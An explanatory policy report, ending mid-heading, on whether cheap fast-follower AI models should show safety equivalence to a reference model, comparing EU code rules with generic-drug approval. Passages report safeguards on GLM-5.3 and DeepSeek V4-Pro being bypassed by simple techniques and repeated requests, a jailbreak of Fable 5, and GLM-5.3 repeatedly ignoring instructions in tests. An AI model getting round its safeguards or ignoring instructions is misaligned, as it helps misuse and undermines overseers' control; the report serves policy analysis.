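# Should AI models that cheaply match the frontier have to prove they are as safe as the models they match?

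## How cheaper models catch up, and how generic drugs are approved

A fast follower is an AI developer, or its model, that nearly matches the capability of a leading model soon afterward and at much lower cost. Followers now trail the best systems by months, and some have far fewer protections against misuse than the models they match. Governments that ask leading developers to test for dangerous abilities therefore have to decide what to ask of fast followers.

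Since 1984, American law has let a company that copies an approved drug skip most clinical trials if it shows that the copy is equivalent to the original. A similar rule for AI would let a follower rely on the existing assessment of a reference model, the model with which evaluators compare the new one. The follower would have to show safety equivalence, meaning that its model, as released, poses no materially greater risk than the reference model.

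Hardly anyone has argued for or against exactly this rule. But three positions can be reconstructed from laws and from statements by laboratories and critics about testing, freely downloadable models and the risk that one more release adds: a shorter review based on equivalence, full testing of every capable model, and lighter duties for followers. Most of the people whose arguments contribute to a position have not endorsed all of it.

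### How a follower catches up

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and then until it carries out tasks well. The first developer to reach a new level of ability pays for the failed experiments as well as the successful one, while later developers pay for much less.

Developers of cheaper models save money partly by reading how others trained theirs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but did not publish how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, along with a paper on its training, so every other developer could start from DeepSeek's method. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an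 analysis by Ege Erdil of how R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

Computing also gets cheaper, and developers learn to get more out of each unit of it. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels that figure speculative. It estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or about one-eleventh as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's general index of capability and Kimi K2.5 scored 148, with overlapping margins of error.

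Using a model also gets cheaper. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the lowest list price for a model of GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices on computer-security tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A task that cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and has similar skill at such tasks. These are advertised prices, which a company can change at will. DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold in August 2026.

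Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the most direct route. It usually goes like this:

1. The follower starts with a model of its own, the student, which it has already trained on a large body of text.
2. It collects a great many prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming problems or multi-step office tasks.
3. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, often through the same paid interface that ordinary customers use, and stores the answers. Where the teacher displays its working, the follower stores that as well.
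4. It throws out bad answers. Software can run the teacher's code against tests or check a sum, and a further model can grade the rest.
5. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
6. It tests the student, finds where it still fails, and goes back to step 2 with more prompts of that kind.

In step 5, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in an answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and p is the probability the student gave it. The penalty for each token is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. An outsider typically gets only the teacher's text, but a developer that distils its own large model into a smaller one can do better because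 it can also see the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher put 60% on one word and 35% on another, the student can learn that both were reasonable.

The method is cheap because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error. Training the teacher to solve a hard problem reliably may have taken an enormous number of attempts, but the student is trained only on the finished solutions, and only for the problems the follower chose to ask about.

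Sources disagree about how good a distilled copy can be. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described distilled models as falling short of the original's full performance while appearing to match it on selected benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and cited the computer-security skills of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Lebovic is right, nobody can assume that a distilled model is weaker, and therefore safer, than the original.

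### Capability, safeguards and propensity

All of this concerns capability, which is what a model can do when someone gets its best performance out of it. How dangerous a released model is also depends on its safeguards and its propensities. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing the capability, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Propensities are what the model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its user or overstepping instructions.

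Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has been tested separately for capability, propensity and safeguards, and a good or bad result on one does not settle the other two. On capability, the security research firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On propensity, Irregular saw the model repeatedly ignore instructions in other tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, tested the safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

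Evaluators often measure capability separately from safety on purpose. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 against leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to customers, because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. In a simulated 32-step break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. A regulator who saw only those two numbers would conclude that Kimi K3 was the less dangerous product. That might be wrong, because the numbers don't measure what an ordinary customer can get each model to do.

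To measure a model's full ability, evaluators try different prompts, tools and settings, a process they call elicitation. AISI did little of this for the open models in its July comparison, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

### What releasing the weights changes

A closed model runs on computers operated by its developer, or by a partner on the developer's behalf. Customers send it questions and get answers back. The developer can filter both, watch for patterns of misuse, ban an account, fix a weakness once it is found, or withdraw the model.

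An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from fully open source models, which also come with their training data and code so that others can replicate the work. The best-known open releases include only the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen of them and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI asks for, so outsiders can run, test and change these models without knowing what went into them.

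Once the weights are out, the developer loses the controls of a closed service for good. As AISI points out, people can strip out safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Trained refusals do travel with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo them easily. AISI's testers did not even have to go that far with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it refused a task, they repeated the request a few times. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, draws the consequence for policy. Most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of companies through which a government can act, by way of filters or checks on customers, and a powerful model that anyone can download is outside that arrangement. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.)

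This permanence is also a large part of the appeal for users. AISI notes that a hospital or a bank can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work, and rely on a version that no supplier will change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights. Licences impose a few conditions, though courts have tested few such terms. According to Lambert, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, while the licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only above a threshold of $10 billion.

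Followers and open-weight models overlap only partly. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through a paid interface, and a leading laboratory could publish its best weights. But most of the followers that worry governments are open-weight models, and nearly all measurements of the gap compare open models with closed ones.

### How far behind followers are

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in computer security. Its testers gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the closed model with the closest success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The lag on the short tasks was therefore four to five months, and the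 upper figure of seven months comes from longer exercises. In the same 32-step simulated break-in, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model not quite seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

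The narrowing may not have lasted. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of security skills. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures are poor evidence of a trend.

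Epoch AI estimated that, in general ability, the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so they redrew the underlying benchmark results at random many times and counted the open model as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the redraws. That is a generous test, and when they required the open model's score to be simply higher, the estimated lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

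Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too small. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Under any rule based on equivalence, a developer that picked its own tests could therefore make its model look several months closer to the reference model than it was.

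Official American estimates of the lag are on the longer side. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind across all its benchmarks, while AISI found that the same model was five months behind on short security tasks. The lag also varies by skill within a single model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability, but similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in security skills.

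The newest figures are from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind, with R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. Raschka also keeps counting after release, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

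All of these methods put a strong follower only months behind the leader. A regulator therefore has roughly two to ten months to learn about a leading model before a cheaper model of similar ability is on the market. In medicine the interval is usually many years, because patents and other exclusive rights keep copies off the market.

### How a generic drug gets approved

In the United States, a company that develops a new drug has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works. The company starts with laboratory and animal studies, then tests the drug in people in three phases: first in a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to learn about dosage and obvious harms; then in a larger group of patients, to look for early signs of benefit; and finally in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually with a comparison group that gets a placebo or an existing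 treatment. The company submits the full results in a new drug application, along with manufacturing details and a proposed label. FDA reviewers examine the data themselves and approve the drug for a stated use if its benefits outweigh its risks. The whole process commonly takes about a decade.

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug approved after 1962 generally had to produce new evidence that the drug was safe and effective, or find enough evidence in published studies. Repeating trials was expensive and meant giving some patients a placebo to establish what the FDA already knew. Congress ended this duplication with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act.

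Under the Act, the maker of a generic files an abbreviated new drug application. It must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, form (such as a tablet or an injection) and route of administration as the reference drug. The label must be essentially the same, and the maker must show that its factory can make the product to a consistent standard. It must also show bioequivalence, meaning the two products deliver the active ingredient to the body at nearly the same rate and to the same extent. In the usual study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions. Staff draw blood at intervals and compare the peak concentration and total exposure, which must agree within statistical limits the FDA sets.

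The FDA has already found that the reference drug works and is acceptably safe, so such a study does not test whether the generic cures anything. The body responds to the molecule regardless of who made it, so if the same amount of it reaches the blood at the same speed, the effects and side effects should be the same. That includes rare or slow-developing harms that the generic's maker never looked for and that a study of a few dozen people could never detect. This shortcut is now widely used, and generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, up from about a fifth in 1984.

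### Five conditions behind the shortcut

This inference depends on five conditions, so similarity to an approved product is not enough to make it safe. When a medicine fails one of them, the law or the FDA requires more than similarity. The following sections examine whether each condition holds for AI models.

1. **The active ingredient is the same.** Chemists can confirm that two samples contain an identical small molecule. They cannot do so for many biological medicines, such as large proteins grown in living cells, and in 2010 Congress created a separate and more demanding route for copies of those.

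2. **One measurable quantity stands in for effect and harm.** For most pills, that is the concentration of the drug in the blood over time. A skin cream acts where the patient rubs it in, so blood levels reveal little, and the FDA has often asked makers of generic creams for comparative trials in patients.

3. **The regulator holds the originator's evidence, and anyone can buy samples.** The FDA can rely on the originator's file without showing it to the generic company. The company, for its part, can ordinarily buy the reference drug on the market and measure its own product against it.

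4. **The reference was itself shown to be safe, and it stays fixed.** A tablet bought this year has the same active content as those in the trials, and the originator needs the FDA's agreement for any important change. If the originator took a drug off the market because it was unsafe or did not work, the FDA may not approve a copy.

5. **The product goes through controlled channels, and the maker can recall it.** Licensed wholesalers and pharmacies handle the drug, and doctors prescribe it. Each batch has a number. When a fault comes to light after approval, the company can trace the bad batches, and pharmacists can take them off the shelf.

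## The case for a shorter review based on equivalence

A shorter review would hold a follower to the same safety standard as the model it matches and change only the evidence the follower has to produce. If the follower compared well with the reference model, it could skip much of the remaining work. Otherwise, it would go through the usual full assessment.

Much of the argument for a shorter review based on equivalence comes from Europe's code of practice for advanced AI models. The code includes the idea, though apparently for a narrower use than approving one company's model by comparison with another's.

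### Saving evaluators' time

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives a fair idea of how much work a full assessment takes.

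Before release, a developer must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; people losing control of the model; and manipulation of the public or of important decision-makers. For each one, it must work out how the harm could happen, run state-of-the-art tests, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must try to bring out the model's abilities at least as hard as a real attacker would, and must check whether its safeguards withstand attack. They need a relevant PhD, a published testing method or about three years' experience in the field. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. At that rate, the four dangers take 80 team-days, and the developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

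Such people are scarce, and the drafters seem to have expected this. A developer that searches early and still finds no qualified outsider may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also explicitly assumed that only a small number of models and companies would fall under these duties. Followers make that assumption harder to sustain. Z.ai alone released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. If every such model needed a full review, specialists would spend much of their time confirming that a new model can do what another could already do in the spring, and would have less time for models with new capabilities.

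The final chapter accepts the general principle. According to its preamble, companies need not repeat assessments that still fit the risk, and a more efficient method that achieves equal safety deserves wider use.

Comparison can also sometimes avoid one of the hardest steps in an ordinary assessment, which is translating benchmark scores into a capacity for real-world harm. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, warns in its sample safety policy for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that there is no clear way to do this. Someone doing a full assessment still has to decide what 60% on a set of hacking tasks means for a power grid. In a comparison, if the reference model also scored 60%, and many people have used it for a long time without disaster, then a follower with the same score and the same protections will probably not cause one either. This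 is close to the reasoning behind generic drugs, but it depends on how long the reference has been in use. A reference drug has usually been in use for many years, while a reference model may have been in use for only four months, which is too short to reveal a rare kind of misuse.

### Keeping cheap entry open

Generic drugs save a lot of money. In an analysis for the FDA, *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), Conrad and Lutter found that when only one company made a generic, it sold for 39% less than the brand had cost before generic competition began. With two generic makers the reduction was 54%, and with six or more it was over 95%. Generics make up most American prescriptions but well under a fifth of spending on prescription drugs.

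AISI's price comparison showed that followers in AI can offer savings on a similar scale. The cost of a full assessment depends mainly on how many dangers the evaluators have to examine, and hardly at all on what the developer charges, so it burdens companies with low prices the most.

Delay matters too. Four more weeks of testing would have lengthened Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 92 if the testing could begin only after training ended.

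But this argument is weaker for AI models than it was for drugs. In 1984 the duty to repeat trials was keeping copies of many drugs off the American market, so removing it let competitors in. Cheap AI models are already on sale, mostly without having passed any comparable review. A shorter review would reduce the expense of a new testing requirement, but it would not make the models cheaper than they are now. The competition argument therefore matters only if governments are going to require something of followers anyway.

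### The same duties for the same capability

Some argue that fairness, as well as safety, is a reason to require some evidence of safety from models that match the frontier. If the same person could do the same damage with either of two models, it is hard to see why only the company that reached that capability first should have to show that its model is safe.

Rules based on the amount of computing used in training can produce that result. The European threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025). By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is well above that threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although the two are about equally capable. On computing alone, only GPT-5 would be subject to the extra duties. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and the Act's underlying definition covers capabilities that match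 or exceed those of the most advanced models. An equivalence rule would start from that comparison and treat computing as a rough guide at most.

Seen this way, the rule adds a burden for many followers. A developer that now releases a model with few safeguards would have to show that those safeguards are as good as the reference model's, or else submit to a full assessment. Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards so easily that it would probably have failed a comparison with a well-protected reference model. Leading laboratories have a commercial interest in a rule that burdens cheaper rivals, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't make the fairness argument wrong.

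### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The nearest existing rule is in Appendix 2 of the European chapter. It lets a company that has signed the code treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", which exempts the company from some of its duties. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

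Samwald and colleagues set three requirements for the reference:

- It has been through the full assessment, with the result that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) has received the report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 is exempt from this requirement.
- The company knows enough about it, including its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The drafters take this for granted if the company built the reference itself. They also take it for granted if the company has everything it would need to assess the reference in full, including the weights. Few companies have that for a competitor's closed model.
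- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The exemption for older models is generous. A model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if no one has assessed it under the code, whereas a generic drug company can copy only a drug that the FDA has found safe and effective.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. **No materially different way of causing harm.** The company works through the risks of the new model and does not foresee any scenario that differs materially from those for the reference.

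2. **Benchmark scores that are no higher.** On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which are quicker and cheaper than a full evaluation but must still be state of the art, every score is equal to or below the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a small increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.

3. **No known difference that would raise the risk.** The company knows of nothing in the model's design, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or access to tools that it could reasonably expect to make the model materially more dangerous than the reference, and has no other grounds for thinking so.

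The benchmark condition limits only how far an AI model may score above its reference. The model may score any amount below it, because a less capable model is assumed, for this purpose, to be safer. A generic drug, by contrast, may deliver neither much more nor much less of the active ingredient than the original. If "worse" means more dangerous, the condition resembles a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new product is worse than the reference by more than a set margin and puts no limit on how much better it may be.

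Benchmark scores alone would not be enough, because a model with average scores and no safeguards could pass. The third condition is meant to catch such a model, and it should also catch many cases in which a follower publishes its weights and the reference is closed, since the chapter lists the method of release and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk. But it covers only differences the company knows about, and Appendix 2 does not specify how hard the company has to look for them.

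The company must also build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference. The drafters give no figure, and choosing one is difficult. In practice, the margin should mean that a company with noisy measurements or incomplete information needs scores some way below the reference's, rather than just matching them.

A reference can lose its status, for instance if an incident gives good reason to think the reference's risks were unacceptable. The company that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or do everything it skipped.

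### What a qualifying model is spared

The exemptions are scattered through the chapter.

| Duty | What a company must normally do | What changes for a qualifying model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk | Waived for each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Access for outsiders after release | Give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards | Waived for each risk on which the model qualifies |
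| Regular updates | Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Waived only if the model qualifies on every risk the company has identified |
| Public summary of the model's safety report | Publish one where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Waived |
| Public summary of the company's safety framework | Publish one where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Waived only if all the company's models qualify |

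In exchange, the company has to explain in its report to the AI Office why the reference model and the new model both meet the criteria. It must still put safeguards in place, watch for problems after release, report serious incidents and update its report if something undermines the case for the model's safety.

It is less clear how much of its own testing a company may drop. None of the specific exemptions covers internal evaluations, but the passage on lost references mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. Under METR's sample policy, which is based on a broad interpretation, the developer runs lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within established bounds.

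On the narrower reading, this shortcut is much smaller than the one for generics. A generic company skips the expensive trials, but the FDA examines its evidence before the product goes on sale. Under the European code, a developer may still have to do most of its own testing but can skip the outside checks. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release and does not have to approve it first. Skipping the outside checks saves independent evaluators' time, which is the strongest efficiency argument, but it also means that perhaps nobody outside the company has tested its claim that the model is equivalent.

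Under a separate exemption, a company need not follow the chapter's rules on protecting a model from thieves and insiders if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Presumably, a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. For this exemption, the company compares only capability, and the downloadable model does not have to be safe.

### How the rule developed

The March 2025 draft was based on a narrower idea. It directed companies to consider "safe originator models" when analysing risk, and excused a model from external assessment before release if it could be "deemed sufficiently safe". An earlier version of METR's sample policy, based on that draft, lets a company that makes minor changes to a model it has already assessed skip some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original clearly hold for the new version. The same policy excuses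 models "similar to other safe models" from external assessment, so the broader idea was already present in some form.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, was among those who welcomed the draft rule. In its comments, titled *EU AI Act*, the company approved of avoiding duplicated effort on derived models.

By July the final text had put similarity at the centre, which was a substantial change. A lightly modified model shares most of its weights with the original, which is about as close as AI gets to two pills containing the same molecule, but two models with similar scores may have little in common internally. The final text's requirement for detailed knowledge of both models is meant to compensate for this.

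Even so, the rule was probably meant for models from a single company. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the French non-profit SaferAI explains it with the example of Anthropic training three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, for release together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has little left to do specifically for them. This is an easy case because Anthropic knows how it built all three and the smaller models are generally less capable. A follower comparing its model with a competitor's has neither advantage.

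Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has used the rule, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a model that qualifies needs no public summary. There has also been little time for disputes to reveal cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

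The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mentioned no revision of the code as of September 2026. It listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, which make the best-known cheap models, were not on the list, so they had not taken on the duties that the rule eases.

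Anthropic uses a smaller version of this idea for its own models. Under its June 2026 framework, the company must publish a new system card, a public document about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. A rule based only on benchmark scores would not require a new card for a model that has materially weaker safeguards but is no more capable than the last one. As in Campos's example, though, the company is comparing its own models with each other, and it uses the result to decide what to publish, without needing a regulator's agreement.

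### How an application might go

Suppose a small company, Larkfield, has built a model called Finch. It is nearly as capable as Heron, which a much larger company released five months earlier, and costs a tenth as much to use. Both companies and the figures below are invented. Larkfield has signed the European code and wants to use Heron as its reference.

1. **Larkfield checks that Heron qualifies.** Heron has been through the full assessment, and the AI Office has the report. Larkfield did not build Heron, so it also needs the weights and all the other information that a full assessment would require. Heron's developer agrees to provide them under a confidentiality contract. A real competitor would have little reason to do so.

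2. **It looks for new ways to cause harm.** Larkfield's staff write out how someone might misuse Finch, or how Finch might escape control, and compare the result with the scenarios for Heron. Both models run as closed services with access to the same tools, and the staff find no material difference. If Larkfield had planned to publish Finch's weights, they would have had to add people stripping out the safeguards on their own machines, and the application might have ended there.

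3. **It runs the same benchmarks on both models.** Each model gets the same tools and the same number of attempts. Scores vary by about two percentage points between repeated runs, so Larkfield decides that Finch must score at least two points below Heron to qualify. Finch gets 66% on biology to Heron's 70%, 58% on hacking to Heron's 61%, and 40% on persuasion to Heron's 43%. On tasks that measure how well a model can evade monitoring, Finch gets 47% and Heron 44%.

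4. **It looks for differences the benchmarks would miss.** The staff compare how the companies trained the two models and how each behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. They also make the same 200 attempts to get past each model's safeguards. Heron gives way six times and Finch five.

5. **It decides risk by risk.** Finch qualifies on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It does not qualify on loss of control, because it scored higher than Heron and Larkfield can't show that the difference is harmless. Larkfield therefore completes the ordinary assessment for that risk and brings in independent evaluators. It needs none for the other three.

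6. **It sends its report to the AI Office.** The report contains the comparison and the reasons for relying on it. Larkfield can release Finch without waiting for approval. Under a rule modelled more closely on drug law, the AI Office would examine the comparison first, and might repeat some of the tests. Because Finch failed to qualify on one risk, Larkfield still owes updates every six months for as long as Finch is among its most capable models. The code does not make clear whether qualifying on three risks out of four removes the need for a public summary, so Larkfield publishes one.

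7. **It keeps watch on Heron as well as Finch.** Three months later, criminals use Heron in a serious cyberattack, and Larkfield concludes that Heron can no longer serve as a reference for that risk. It has six months to find another reference or complete the cyber assessment it skipped. It can go on selling Finch in the meantime, unless the attack also gives it reason to think that Finch's own risks are unacceptable.

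## The case for full testing of every capable model

In the invented example, no outsider tested whether Finch could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Supporters of full testing would object, because they think any model that might do serious damage needs to be tested directly, whoever built it and however closely it resembles a model already on the market. Evaluators would examine the model's capabilities, safeguards and propensities and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They could reuse the questions from another model's tests, but not the results.

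Anthropic, the head of Google DeepMind, the think tank Third Way and several members of Congress all proposed some form of compulsory testing in 2026. None of them was responding to an equivalence rule, so the case against one here is inferred from their reasons for wanting tests.

### Why approval of one model does not cover another

When a regulator accepts the risk of a closed model, it also relies on the model's filters, the developer's choice of customers and the staff who watch for misuse. A follower may match the model's capabilities without any of these safeguards. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for Third Way, proposes that developers release powerful models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. If a regulator had cleared the reference model only for those defenders, an equally capable follower that anyone could buy would be much riskier.

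Two equally skilled models can also fail in different ways. On 12 June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar to Fable 5 in capability, but a successful or failed attempt to break one model's safeguards is not evidence about the other's.

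Testing can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that testers tend to study dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Comparing a model with a reference model narrows the search further, because it concentrates on dangers someone has already looked for in the reference. Full testing is also limited by what testers can imagine, but it gives a second group a chance to notice something new.

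The argument for an absolute standard is that an equivalence rule limits only the difference in risk between two models, while the public is exposed to the total. A July 2026 House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk without reference to other models, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

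Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator accepts a reference model with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and ten equally risky followers then qualify by comparison. If each model can fail independently, the yearly chance that at least one of the eleven contributes to a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹¹, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the risk the regulator accepted. If the danger comes instead from a few criminals who would use whichever model was available, the tenth follower adds very little risk.

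Full testing alone would not fix this, because eleven models that each passed at 1 in 1,000 would together carry the same 1.1% risk. But a regulator who judges each model's risk directly can tighten the limit as the number of models grows, while a pure equivalence rule keeps it at the reference model's level of risk.

A generic drug's approval rests on the FDA's finding that the drug it copies is acceptable in its own right, but American AI models have mostly had no such finding. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written after the government's interventions in June 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. A follower that matched a leading American model would therefore have matched a product that nobody had been legally required to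 prove safe.

### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's statement

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a law that Anthropic would like governments, chiefly the American federal government, to pass. The requirement to publish system cards, mentioned earlier, is part of this proposed law and would apply to every developer the law covered.

Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. They would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk. Anthropic has supported state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publication is no longer enough. It cites as an example Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious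 security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, get access to the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement about how large the risks are. To stop companies from picking a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

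Anthropic is less definite about who should be able to stop a release, and offers several options. In one, a government agency could act when:

- a developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

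The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. They could also require it to hold all covered models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". A model as capable as the leader's would then have to meet the same requirements. This is nearly the opposite of drug law, under which a generic drug gets a shorter review because it is equivalent to an existing one.

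Even so, the proposed law falls short of full testing for every capable model. It covers only very large developers, so it would miss many followers. The outside evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report but would not have to clear each model before release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued more broadly in a statement Anthropic published in July that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei opposed the ban, arguing that it would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

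On this view, a government should test a model to find out whether open weights make it more dangerous, rather than decide in advance. Amodei also disagreed with an open letter from technology companies that expected broad access to favour defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years to organise. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has the same interest in preventing them.

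### Hassabis's standards body and Third Way's vetting

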